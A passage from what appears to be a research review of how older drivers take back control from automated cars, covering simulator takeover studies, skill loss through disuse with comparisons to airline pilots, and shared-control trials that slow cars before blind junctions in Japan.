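Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) ran the most detailed of the earlier experiments on age, reported in *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving on driver’s takeover*. They tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 (average 71). The car drove itself for one minute, on a city road at 30 mph or a motorway at 60 mph, and then came upon a stationary car. Each person did the test once while watching the road and once while reading aloud from a tablet set 45 degrees to the left. Drivers had 20 seconds to take back control, whereas earlier experiments with older drivers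 had allowed between 4.5 and 7.5 seconds.

| Average, in seconds | Younger, watching | Younger, reading | Older, watching | Older, reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction time | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.37 | 2.92 |
| Takeover time | 2.60 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 4.47 |
| Time until indicating | 6.58 | 7.41 | 6.56 | 10.09 |
| Time to collision | 10.53 | 10.14 | 11.96 | 8.68 |

The older drivers took over as quickly as the younger ones when both were watching the road. Reading added about half a second to the younger group's takeover time and more than two seconds to the older group's. The effect size on takeover time was 0.11 for age alone, 0.47 for reading, and 0.25 for the extra delay that reading caused in older people. The older drivers seem to have needed more time to leave one task and make sense of another. Stiff arms and legs are unlikely to be the main reason for the delay, since they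 would also have slowed the older drivers when they were watching the road.

Nobody crashed, and only one takeover was critical, which the researchers defined as less than 1.5 seconds to collision. That driver was in the older group and had been reading. Older drivers handled the controls more roughly than younger drivers, whether or not they had been reading. Their steering varied by 8.5 degrees on average, compared with 5.2 in the younger group (effect size 0.18), and they braked, accelerated or swerved harder (effect size 0.07).

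Li and colleagues conclude that 20 seconds' notice seemed enough for both age groups. They showed this only on a straight road with one stationary car and no other traffic. Giving 20 seconds' notice at 60 mph also requires information about an obstacle more than 500 metres ahead, perhaps round a bend or behind a lorry, and the team doubts that the car's own sensors could always provide it.

The younger drivers were an imperfect comparison group. They came mainly from the university, and 15 of the 37 drove no more than 3,000 miles a year, compared with six of the 39 older drivers. If regular driving helps in a takeover, the experiment may have understated the effect of age because the older group was more practised.

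### Snow and fog

The same team varied the weather in a second set of runs. *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles in adverse weather conditions* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) reports on 76 people whose ages and mileages exactly match those in the other paper. Its clear-weather results also match the reading results in the table to within a hundredth of a second, so both sets of results probably come from the same drives. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence that older drivers are slower.

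Everyone read aloud until the request to take back control, and again had 20 seconds to respond. Visibility was about 1,000 metres in clear weather, 400 in rain, 200 in snow and 100 in fog. In clear weather and rain, there was one collision or critical encounter in each age group. In snow, the older group had 17 and the younger group had 6. In fog, the older group had 26 and the younger group had 24.

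Takeover times barely show this. Older drivers took 4.46 seconds on average in clear weather and 4.36 in fog, while younger drivers slowed from 3.09 to 4.24. On the motorway, the request came 536 metres before the stationary car, but in fog the driver could not see that car until it was 100 metres away, or less than four seconds at 60 mph. A driver could therefore take control promptly and still not know why the car had asked her to. Explaining the reason might help. In a further experiment for his doctoral thesis, *Investigating Older Drivers' Takeover Performance and Requirements*, Li (2019) compared three displays and found that drivers benefited most from the one that gave the vehicle's status and the reason for the takeover.

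The crash counts in fog don't predict what would happen on a real motorway, because the simulated car drove at full speed whatever the weather and the simulator could not make the road slippery. A Level 3 system designed for good weather also should not be driving in thick fog, although a driver might still meet a sudden bank of it. The snow result is more informative about ageing, because the older group had almost three times as many collisions and critical encounters even though it took over only 0.4 seconds later on average.

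### Experiments with less time or less distraction

An earlier, often cited experiment found that older drivers took back control as fast as younger ones. *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving* (Körber, Gold and colleagues, 2016) compared 36 drivers aged 60 or over with 36 aged 28 or under. Participants had at most 7.5 seconds to take over, and some answered quiz questions over a hands-free phone beforehand. The older drivers braked more often and harder, and kept a longer time to collision. Heavier traffic and the phone task affected both groups equally.

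Li's team offers two explanations for the contrast with its own results. A phone quiz, unlike reading aloud from a tablet at one side, lets drivers watch the road and is easy to break off. A short time budget may also push everyone to act immediately, whereas a long one lets cautious drivers respond slowly. The older drivers' harder braking may show good judgement, since braking gains time, or it may show that they had not yet found a gap in the next lane. On a real motorway, the safety of braking hard would also depend on whether the driver behind could stop.

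Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, gave people even less time. They tested 35 drivers under 35 and 35 drivers over 65 (average age 73) at a desktop simulator in Tsukuba, Japan. The car ahead changed lanes at 90 km/h and revealed a stationary truck 100 metres away, which left four seconds. Other cars filled the next lane at 50-metre intervals. In one run, participants had been listening to a series of letters and pressing a button whenever they heard a particular one.

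Older drivers steered less steadily, and the reported statistics imply an effect size of about 0.14. Time to collision did not differ significantly between the groups, although the paper's discussion contradicts this at one point. Time to collision averaged about one second, below the level that the Newcastle team counted as critical, so the task was close to the limit for both groups. After the letter task, 15 of the 35 younger drivers pressed the accelerator, compared with six of the 35 older ones. The older drivers may have made up for unsteady steering by driving more slowly.

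A Coventry University study, *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), compared how 42 older and 40 younger drivers took over from Level 2 automation. The older group's average age was only 65.5, and the younger group's was 37. A hazard appeared after 7.5 minutes and again after 38.5 minutes. Some participants monitored the road, while others were free to do a side activity. The older drivers took over later, kept their lane less well, and braked, accelerated or swerved harder. Side activities also raised the collision rate.

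The older drivers in that study were less drowsy and spent a smaller share of their time looking at the side activities, but still took over worse. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 articles, also found that younger drivers were more prone to drowsiness and older drivers were worse at taking over. The evidence on distraction is less consistent. According to a research report published by VDA, the German car industry association, older people want to be able to monitor the automation. The Newcastle results suggest that older people who do monitor it may take over as promptly as younger people, but the Coventry results are less encouraging.

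Practice and system design can make older drivers respond faster than younger ones. In *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021), a study of traffic jam systems, 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 approached a slow queue and could change lanes or stay in their lane. Women over 45 who had used automation before responded in an average of 4.7 seconds when the car suggested changing lanes. Men under 45 who were new to automation took 10.8 seconds when the car slowed down without making a suggestion. Each of these groups had only five people, "older" meant over 45, and nobody faced a collision, so the result shows little about emergencies in old age.

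### Memory, attention and cognitive impairment

Since people of the same age differ so much, some researchers have looked for the abilities that help a driver take over well. Peng's team measured executive function, the mental control used to hold information, ignore distractions and switch between tasks. In one test, participants saw a digit inside a square. If the square was dashed, they judged whether the digit was odd or even, and if it was solid, they judged whether the digit was above or below five.

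People who switched tasks easily steered more steadily after the letter task (a correlation of 0.29 in size). Without the letter task, people who updated their memory more accurately steered more steadily (0.26). In each case, the two measures share less than a tenth of their variation, calculated by squaring the correlation. The team also pooled both age groups. Older people did worse on the mental tests and steered less steadily, so age might have produced the link in another way, such as through weaker arms or less experience with computer games. Five mental scores, two driving measures and two conditions also give 20 possible correlations, of which one would probably pass the usual significance test by chance. Peng and colleagues suggest that their results could guide a screening test for older drivers, but the correlations are too weak for deciding who may use a Level 3 car.

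Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, used a harder traffic scene and a simpler outcome measure. Participants read scrolling text for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h. The leading car then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached from behind in the next lane. Drivers succeeded if they hit nothing, whether they moved between the faster cars, waited for both to pass or stopped.

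A statistical model based on the drivers' test results and driving experience classified 71 per cent of the outcomes correctly. The most useful predictor was spatial working memory, measured by having people reproduce a sequence of positions. This makes sense, because the first of the fast cars entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, and the driver had to remember it was there. Hand-eye coordination and annual mileage also predicted success. Surprisingly, people who were better at suppressing an impulse crashed more often. The team suggests that they may have concentrated too hard on the reading.

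In the earlier study that supplied the scene, 59 per cent of drivers collided. If the rate was similar in this experiment, predicting a crash for every driver would have been right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when using memory tests. The participants were aged 20 to 60. Working memory tends to decline later in life, so the finding gives a reason to expect trouble at 78, but the experiment does not show it.

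Hajian, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of cognitive impairment directly in *Conditionally Automated Vehicle Driving Performance Across Different Cognitive Groups*. They studied 27 people in Toronto, in three groups whose average ages were between 74 and 76. Ten had normal cognition, ten had subjective cognitive decline, meaning that they had noticed a decline that ordinary tests do not confirm, and seven had mild cognitive impairment or very mild dementia. Each person received four takeover requests in a ten-minute drive, on straight and curved roads and at city and motorway speeds.

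The team found no significant difference between the groups in reaction time, steering or lane keeping. Participants reacted faster on curves but steered more and strayed further from the lane. The team suggests that Level 3 cars may support older people with cognitive impairment, but warns that its sample was small.

The sample was too small to support even that suggestion. By a rough calculation, an experiment that compares ten people with seven on a single takeover has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations. Among Newcastle's older readers, that would have been a delay of more than two seconds. Averaging four takeovers improves the chance of detection somewhat, but a delay large enough to matter on a motorway could still be missed. The experiment also provides no evidence about people with more advanced dementia,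 and it does not show that a Level 3 car is safe for a woman of 78 with a new diagnosis.

### Why the reviews disagree

A review of 14 simulator reports from about a decade found that older adults took back control less well in five. A much larger analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined average takeover times from 129 studies and found no consistent effect of age. Takeovers were faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when drivers were alerted by a sound or vibration rather than only a visual request or no request. They were slower when people held a device or did a visual task.

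Differences in what the studies measured and tested may explain why their results seem to conflict. The analysis of 129 studies covers only takeover time, and Peng's results for older drivers show that people can handle the car differently without a clear difference in safety margin. Urgent takeovers push every driver to respond quickly, and tasks that leave the eyes on the road may hide the delay that the Newcastle researchers found after drivers had been reading. Averaging all these situations together can hide an effect of age that appears in only some of them.

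Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. An experiment with 36 people in each age group has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Five of the 14 reports found poorer takeovers among older drivers, but that does not mean the other nine showed older and younger drivers to be equal. According to the smaller review, most of its articles found older adults slower overall, but they agreed less about takeover quality.

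The older volunteers may also be fitter than other people their age. Li and colleagues recruited partly from an existing group of older drivers, and Peng's team accepted only active drivers in normal health. People who have begun to doubt their driving are less likely to sign up to have it tested. The experiments can therefore show that a healthy 70-year-old often manages to take back control, but they leave out many of the people for whom a family would consider buying an automated car.

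The experiments suggest that age has a modest effect on how quickly drivers take back control, and a larger one after an absorbing visual task. The effect on how smoothly they do so is somewhat more consistent. The experiments do not support an age limit, because the variation within each age group is large compared with the difference between the group averages.

### How many drivers would respond too late?

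A takeover budget of seven seconds has to allow for slow responses, even when the average takeover time is only three or four seconds. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, meaning that most people respond fairly quickly while a few take much longer. The analysis of 129 studies also found that takeover times vary more when the mean is longer.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose, with invented inputs, that one group takes three seconds on average and another takes four, and that the standard deviation is half the mean in both. The calculation is:

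σ² = ln(1 + 0.5²), so σ ≈ 0.47

μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2

z = (ln(time budget) − μ) ÷ σ

For a mean of four seconds and a budget of seven, z is about 1.42, and about 8 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

After touching the controls, a driver still has to avoid the obstacle. Liang's team describes an experiment that tested margins of three to six seconds after the takeover and found that four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions below the chosen rate. The last two columns therefore count a driver as late if she takes over with less than four seconds left.

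| Mean takeover time (invented) | No input within 7 s | No input within 10 s | Less than 4 s left, 7 s budget | Less than 4 s left, 10 s budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 2% | 0.3% | 41% | 4% |
| 4 seconds | 8% | 1.5% | 65% | 14% |

When the average takeover time is one second longer, almost four times as many drivers fail to take back control within a seven-second budget. A difference between averages that looks modest can therefore matter a good deal for safety. Extending the budget by three seconds helps both groups more than making the slower group one second faster would.

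The assumed spread is somewhat wide for clear weather. In the Newcastle experiment, older drivers who were reading took an average of 4.46 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.61 seconds (36 per cent of the mean). If their times were lognormal, about 7 per cent would have exceeded seven seconds. But they had 20 seconds available, and people tend to respond faster when they have less time. For the same reason, the 41 and 65 per cent in the table are probably too high. Those percentages also count drivers with a thin margin, many of whom would not crash.

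Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take back control, though Liang's team cites evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Researchers' recommendations range from five to 15 seconds. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If the request comes very early, however, a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake it for a false alarm. The car could also adjust the time to the driver.

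The ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157 differs from these time budgets because the car begins to stop by itself when the time is up. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. *Learning From Drivers* gives the regulation's minimum transition time as four seconds, but that appears to be the deadline for the car to escalate its warning.

In an experiment, the simulated car usually drives on towards the obstacle, so a driver who has ten seconds to take over and needs 11 hits it. An approved Level 3 car should already be slowing down by then. The 0.3 and 1.5 per cent in the table would then be drivers whose car began to stop by itself, which is much better than a collision but may leave them stationary in a motorway lane. Having ten seconds also does not guarantee that a driver will respond well. A driver who grabs the wheel after five seconds without understanding the scene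 ends the car's control sooner than one who does nothing.

The late 1.5 per cent could be ordinary drivers who are slow once in every 67 takeovers, or a few people who are slow nearly every time. An experiment that gives each person one or two takeovers cannot distinguish these cases. A test before first use could identify the consistently slow drivers, and Li and colleagues recommend one for older people, followed by training based on the result. Schnebelen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practice made drivers respond faster but did not improve where they looked, so training may not fix everything.

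### What simulators cannot show

Volunteers in a simulator know that they can't be hurt and that something is likely to happen soon. In the Newcastle experiment, it happened after one minute. A driver who has used a Level 3 car for two years without an awkward takeover may be absorbed in a novel, or asleep, when the request comes. Her experience could also help, since she would know the sound of the warning and where to put her hands. None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary use.

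Older people are also more likely to feel sick in a simulator, which is one reason the Newcastle drives were so short. Those who cannot tolerate it are missing from the results. A simulator that does not move gives no sensation of braking or swerving, so some of the older drivers' rough steering may reflect difficulty with unfamiliar equipment. The desktop screen in Tsukuba covered only about 45 degrees of view, so drivers with stiff necks had little need to turn their heads. According to Liang and colleagues, takeover times can differ substantially between real cars and simulators.

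Researchers may also exclude some of the most important failures from their analysis. Schnebelen's team excluded five of its 118 participants for technical problems or improper takeovers, which included losing control of the car and not responding to the request at all. There are good statistical reasons to exclude failed runs, but drivers who do not respond are the ones who need a car that can stop safely.

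Nearly all the scenes involve a blocked lane on an open road. This suits present Level 3 systems but leaves out the junctions where older drivers have most of their trouble. The Newcastle sample also included nobody older than 81.

The researchers compared older people with younger people, or reading with watching. They did not establish whether the 78-year-old woman would have avoided the stationary car more often if she had been driving all along, which is the comparison that would help her most. Simulator experiments also can't show how many requests to take back control she would face in a year, because that depends on the car and the roads she uses.

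## Studies of skill lost through disuse

A driver who has let her car do much of the driving for five years may be worse at taking back control than she was on the day she bought it. The takeover experiments were too short to show this. Studies that look for change over time often use "skill loss" for three effects that have different causes and probably need different remedies.

Carry-over happens in the first minutes after the system goes off, when the driver still behaves as if it were on. Over months, her habits may change. She might stop looking over her shoulder, for example, because a light in the mirror normally warns her of a car alongside. Over years, she may lose the skill itself. A rough way to tell a changed habit from a lost skill is to ask her to drive as carefully as she can. If she looks over her shoulder and judges the gap correctly, only her habits have changed. If she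 tries and still misjudges it, she has lost some ability, through disuse or age.

### The first minutes after automation

Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, measured carry-over in a driving simulator at the University of Washington. She recruited 48 drivers aged 25 to 54, each of whom made a total of eight drives of about 20 minutes, spread over three days within a week. For 30 of them, a lane-keeping system steered during the middle four drives while they controlled the speed. The other 18 drove manually throughout. From the second drive to the seventh, everyone also did touchscreen tasks at their own pace, such as choosing a song or dialling a number.

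The second and seventh drives make the fairest comparison, because both were manual and both included the tasks. Miller measured how much the car wandered in its lane, using the standard deviation of its position:

wander = √[sum of (position − average position)² ÷ (number of readings − 1)]

Her regression results imply that wander rose by about 16 per cent between those two drives in the lane-keeping group and fell by about 9 per cent in the control group. On straight road, the lane-keeping group's increase was about three inches. Miller suggests that this could add up to five feet over a half-hour drive, but a standard deviation does not accumulate that way.

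The lane-keeping group also went on looking at the touchscreen for longer at a time after the system had gone.

| Glances at the touchscreen | Control, drive 2 | Control, drive 7 | Lane-keeping group, drive 2 | Lane-keeping group, drive 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 1.50 s | 1.50 s | 1.54 s | 1.90 s |
| 90th percentile length | 2.26 s | 2.20 s | 2.42 s | 3.01 s |
| Share longer than 2 s | 19% | 19% | 22% | 36% |

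These drivers also followed the car ahead more closely. Their time to collision was about a third shorter in the seventh drive than in the second, after adjusting for the change in the control group. The system had never controlled their speed, so the effect had spread to a task they had done themselves throughout.

Eighty minutes of automation is unlikely to have destroyed a skill built up over years, and results from the eighth drive suggest that it didn't. The lane-keeping group's wander in that drive was within 4 per cent of its level in the first drive, and neither drive had touchscreen tasks. The group still did worse than the control group, mainly because the control group's wander had fallen by about 13 per cent. The control group had spent 80 more minutes steering the simulator by hand, and much of the difference between the groups may be due to that extra practice.

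A likely explanation for the results of the seventh drive is that people had learned to take long looks at the screen while the car steered, and kept doing so. Miller favours the theory that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of it, though she acknowledges that her drivers may still have been learning to combine the tasks. She told them before each drive whether the system would be on, and a driver whose system switched off unexpectedly might do worse.

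Carry-over from automated driving may continue after a driver leaves the motorway. Miller cites an experiment by Skottke and colleagues (2014) in which drivers kept shorter gaps to the vehicle ahead for 10 km after highly automated driving ended. At 120 km/h, 10 km takes five minutes, long enough for the 78-year-old woman to leave the motorway and reach the first junctions in town. She might do better to switch the system off a few kilometres before her exit, although neither experiment tested this.

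### Habits formed over weeks and months

The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) is more optimistic, but it is about a different question. The researchers divided 48 drivers into four groups. One had lane-keeping help, another had a form of adaptive cruise control that kept the car half a second behind the one ahead, a third had both and the fourth had neither. Each person drove in a simulator four times over about two weeks. In the first and last sessions, a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck, timed so that a driver who did nothing would hit it.

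If drivers had come to rely on the systems in a harmful way, they should have crashed more often in the last session. The crash rate fell from 100 to 67 per cent among drivers with both systems, and from 92 to 75 per cent in both the cruise control group and the group with neither system. It rose from 75 to 92 per cent in the group with lane keeping alone. None of these changes was statistically significant. The percentages imply groups of 12, so a change of 17 points is only two people.

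The emergencies were also so hard that more than 80 per cent of drivers hit the deer and a similar share hit the barrel, which left little room to detect a decline. The researchers concluded that four sessions with the systems had not reduced people's ability to respond in an emergency. But the assisted groups never had a session without their systems, so the experiment did not test whether they could still drive as well unaided.

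In *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, a simulator study by Moeckli, Brown and colleagues, drivers also did not seem to grow more complacent with experience, although their trust in the system rose. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites a month-long study in which drivers came to understand a collision-avoidance system better, and respond better to it, as they gained experience.

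Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed sixty Australian drivers by telephone, and many thought some of their driving skills had declined. Most of the complaints were about parking. One participant's wife had struggled to reverse into a space when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Another participant had driven their son's car, forgotten that it had no parking sensors, and braked just short of a pole. A third was so used to a blind-spot light that, in a car without one, they took the lack of a light as a sign that there was no traffic.

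Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios group the parking complaints under "degradation of driving skills", but interviews can't establish that skill declined. Participants reported what they believed about their own driving or their spouse's, and nobody tested how well these drivers parked before or after they got the equipment. The near miss with the pole sounds like a changed habit, since the driver was waiting for a beep and could presumably have looked round. The woman in the borrowed car may have lost some skill, or only confidence. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had owned their current car for less than two years, and only nine were over 60.

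Researchers can still use the interviews to choose which skills to test first. A driver with a reversing camera, for example, may use it every time she parks and get no practice parking without it. If the interviewees are right, drivers can come to depend even on aids that only supply information.

### No long-term measurements on drivers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well people drive unaided after years of using automation. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios say that research on how drivers' behaviour changes in real conditions is limited. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), which reports an experiment on partially automated driving, calls for longer studies because the experiment was too short to show how drivers adapt, even over days. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding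 Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes a study that gave newcomers to automation several weeks of real-world driving. Several weeks may be long enough for habits to form but is probably too short for a skill practised over fifty years to fade.

A long study of older drivers would also have to separate disuse from ageing, since both happen over the same years. Researchers could test two groups of the same age in a car without automation, then test them again later:

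loss through disuse = change among users − change among non-users

Suppose, with invented figures, that users of automated cars make 10 errors on a test route at age 73 and 16 at 78, while non-users go from 10 to 14. Ageing would account for four of the users' six extra errors and disuse for the other two, but only if the groups were otherwise alike. People who feel their driving getting worse may be more likely to buy an automated car, and their driving would have declined faster even without it.

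According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists whose hospitals introduced software that points out growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations without the software, the doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4 per cent before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. That looks like skill loss within a short time, but critics pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. Some other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly.

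### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, and researchers have tested their manual flying in simulators. Ebbatson and colleagues tested 66 pilots and found that those who had recently flown more by hand tended to handle the aircraft better (*The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots*, 2010).

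Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a similar pattern in *Flying the needles*. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study compared different pilots at one point in time, so it does not show that any individual got worse, and the two groups fly different aircraft. But experience alone can't easily explain the result, because pilots with long careers still flew less accurately if they had little recent practice.

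In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) studied pilots' thinking as well as their handling of the aircraft. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation they could use, graded their flying, and asked them during the flight what they were thinking about. Most still scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these tasks.

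*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the aviation research as showing that hand skills stay largely intact while thinking skills degrade. That fits Casner's results, but Haslbeck and Hoermann write in their paper's subtitle that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". The two findings are compatible because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from a path, and a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still satisfy an examiner. A safer summary is that hand skills last better than thinking skills.

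Research outside aviation also supports that order. In *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*, Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined earlier experiments and found that physical tasks held up better than mental ones. Performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. That figure is for skills people had stopped using altogether, many of them recently learned, so it probably overstates the loss for someone who still drives to the shops.

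If drivers follow the same pattern, the 78-year-old woman would keep her steering skill but lose some of her ability to read traffic, anticipate what others will do and choose when to go. Ageing can already weaken these abilities, and she needs them at junctions. However, nobody has shown that drivers follow this pattern, and some of the tasks that troubled Casner's pilots, such as working out a position from instruments, have no close equivalent in a car.

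Pilots also differ from drivers in ways that could make the comparison too hopeful. Airlines select pilots, then retrain and test them in simulators, typically every six to twelve months, so those who decline badly get more training or stop flying. A motorist may take a driving test at 18 and never take another. Airline pilots generally have to retire at 65, so these studies include nobody near 78. A pilot also has a colleague in the next seat and often has minutes to work out what has gone wrong.

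In other respects, the comparison with pilots may overstate the risk to drivers. A long-haul pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes at each end of a flight, and make only a few flights a month. The Australian interviewees drove for an average of 6.3 hours a week. If automation did half of that driving, they would still drive by hand for more than 160 hours a year. Serious loss of basic car control therefore seems unlikely at Level 2, at least among people who learned to drive without automation. It is more plausible for people who use automation on nearly every road or who already drive very little.

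### Practice and training

The studies of pilots suggest that regularly switching the automation off could remedy the loss of skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The evidence is mostly a correlation between recent practice and better flying, but pilots who fly well may also choose to fly by hand more often. No trial appears to have compared drivers assigned to a schedule of manual driving with drivers who used their automation as they liked.

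A driver who wanted to practise without automation would gain little from steering along an empty motorway, since that is probably the skill she will keep longest. Junctions, unfamiliar routes and parking without the camera would be more useful practice. They also carry more risk of a collision, so it would be safer to start at quiet times, perhaps with an instructor.

Researchers have tested refresher training on older drivers, though to counter the effects of ageing rather than automation. In *The effect of active versus passive training strategies on improving older drivers' scanning in intersections*, Romoser and Fisher (2009) divided 54 older drivers into three groups. The first watched recordings of their own driving, with feedback on where they had failed to look, and then practised in a simulator. The second had classroom teaching, and the third had no training. The first group became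 nearly twice as likely to look again for traffic while turning, both in the simulator and on real roads. The other two did not improve. Two years later, Romoser (2013) found that the first group still took these second looks more than one and a half times as often as they had before training.

If an hour or two of practice can correct a driver's failure to look, at least part of that failure was habit, even though it resembles a symptom of age. The same practice might therefore help restore a habit of looking that automation had weakened. However, the study measured glances rather than crashes, and a driver who looks twice may still misjudge the speed of what she sees.

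Another possibility is to design the automation so that people learn while it helps them. In ordinary shared control, the computer mixes its own commands with the driver's, and she may not know which of them kept the car straight. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tried a different method, partly developed at Toyota's research institute. The computer estimates how much a learner could gain from practising in a given situation:

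learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

If the situation is too easy, she does well either way and the difference is small. If it is too hard, she does badly even with help, and the difference is again small. The computer steers her towards the situations in between and reduces its help when she gets there:

help given = normal help × (1 − learnability)

Learnability is rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. If the computer normally supplies 60 per cent of the control (an invented figure) and learnability is 0.5, the computer supplies 30 per cent. A learner who is parking might find the car slightly out of line, but just within her ability to correct.

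The team tested this on 60 people learning to race or to parallel park in a simulator. People trained with it improved at driving unaided by up to seven times as much as those trained with ordinary shared control, and had half as many collisions as those who practised without help. The sevenfold figure is the best result, and such a ratio can be large because the comparison group improved only slightly.

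Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to prevent skill loss, but they tested it on people who were learning a skill rather than experienced drivers who were losing one. The method might suit a refresher course in a simulator or an empty car park. On a public road, a system that deliberately gave a 78-year-old driver less help in a situation she found difficult would put other people at risk as well as her.

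## Trials of cars that share control with older drivers

In shared control, an older driver keeps driving while the car corrects or limits what she does, so she gets more help without having to supervise the car. In principle, the car could do more as her ability declines. *Intelligent Driving System for Safer Automobiles* (Inoue, Raksincharoensak and Inoue, 2017) proposed a shared-control system for elderly drivers in Japan. It contains a model of an experienced driver, intended to compensate for the older driver's reduced ability to notice hazards and decide what to do.

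Such a system works roughly as follows:

1. The car estimates where a hazard could appear, including one that nobody can see yet, such as a cyclist behind a wall.
2. It calculates what a careful, experienced driver would do there.
3. It compares this with what the person is doing.
4. If the difference is too large, it advises her, adds force to the controls or overrides her.

A driver can ignore advice. *Shared Control in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Raksincharoensak, 2016) describes a system that adds force to the controls early, while the risk is still rising, so that the driver feels the correction but can push against it. If the car instead overrides her, for example by braking while her foot is on the accelerator, she can neither ignore it nor push back.

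### Slowing down before a blind junction

Automatic emergency braking starts once the car detects a hazard, which may be too late if a child runs out from behind a parked van. Experienced drivers slow down in such places before they see a hazard. Saito, Yoshimi and colleagues, in *Effects of a Driver Assistance System with Foresighted Deceleration Control*, tested a car that does the same. They used public roads in Koganei, a city in Tokyo, and analysed one junction where walls hide the side road.

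The car aims for the highest speed at which emergency braking could still prevent a collision if a cyclist rode out at 3 metres a second. That speed depends largely on the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The team assumed that the emergency system reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The car would need about 4.7 metres to stop from 17 km/h, but only 1.8 metres from 8.36 km/h. The team set the target speed at 8.36 km/h, the average speed of driving instructors at the same junction. Its own calculation gave almost the same speed.

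The car finds the junction on a digital map. When it is 7.5 seconds away, it sounds an alert and shows the driver an icon. At five seconds it begins to brake if it is going too fast, and it ignores the accelerator until just before the junction. The driver can still brake, and the car applies whichever braking command is stronger. At 30 km/h, the speed limit there, a car five seconds away is about 42 metres from the junction, so it can slow gently, at roughly 0.8 m/s².

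Saito and colleagues recruited 70 drivers aged 65 to 85 and 67 aged 22 to 30. Some drove without help, some received the alert and a "slow down" sign, and others received the braking as well. Everyone drove for about 47 minutes beside an instructor who had his own brake. The table covers the 108 people in the analysis.

| Group | Drivers | Average speed at the junction | Estimated impact speed | Largest head turn, average | Drivers who braked |
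| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, no help | 20 | 17.2 km/h | 12.8 km/h | 23° | 18 |
| Older, warnings | 19 | 13.4 km/h | 6.3 km/h | 22° | 17 |
| Older, warnings and braking | 18 | 9.0 km/h | 0 | 29° | 12 |
| Younger, no help | 18 | 18.3 km/h | 13.8 km/h | 15° | 14 |
| Younger, warnings | 18 | 19.6 km/h | 16.0 km/h | 15° | 14 |
| Younger, warnings and braking | 15 | 9.8 km/h | 0 | 30° | 5 |

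The trial did not count real collisions, and its impact speeds are for an imaginary cyclist. The team chose the target speed because emergency braking could prevent the collision at that speed, so a car that slowed to it was almost certain to score zero. The zeros therefore confirm little more than that the car slowed down as intended.

The head turns are more interesting than the slowing, because the drivers decided where to look. Across both age groups, drivers turned their heads about ten degrees further when the car braked for them, but most of that increase came from the younger drivers. The older drivers' increase was about six degrees, which by a rough calculation could easily be chance in groups of 18 and 20.

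Warnings alone had no reliable effect on speed. Older drivers who received them passed the junction almost 4 km/h more slowly than those without help, but they were six years older on average, which may explain part of the difference. Saito's team also cites a simulator study in which about 30 per cent of older participants could not avoid a crash after a collision warning. Automatic braking would give the 78-year-old woman more time. During the extra second she needs, her car would travel 4.8 metres at the unassisted group's average speed, but only 2.5 metres at the speed of the group whose car braked.

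The system brings her to the junction slowly but does not help her judge when a gap in traffic is large enough to go. Misjudged gaps cause many of the junction crashes of drivers in their seventies.

### Drivers who resist the system or lean on it

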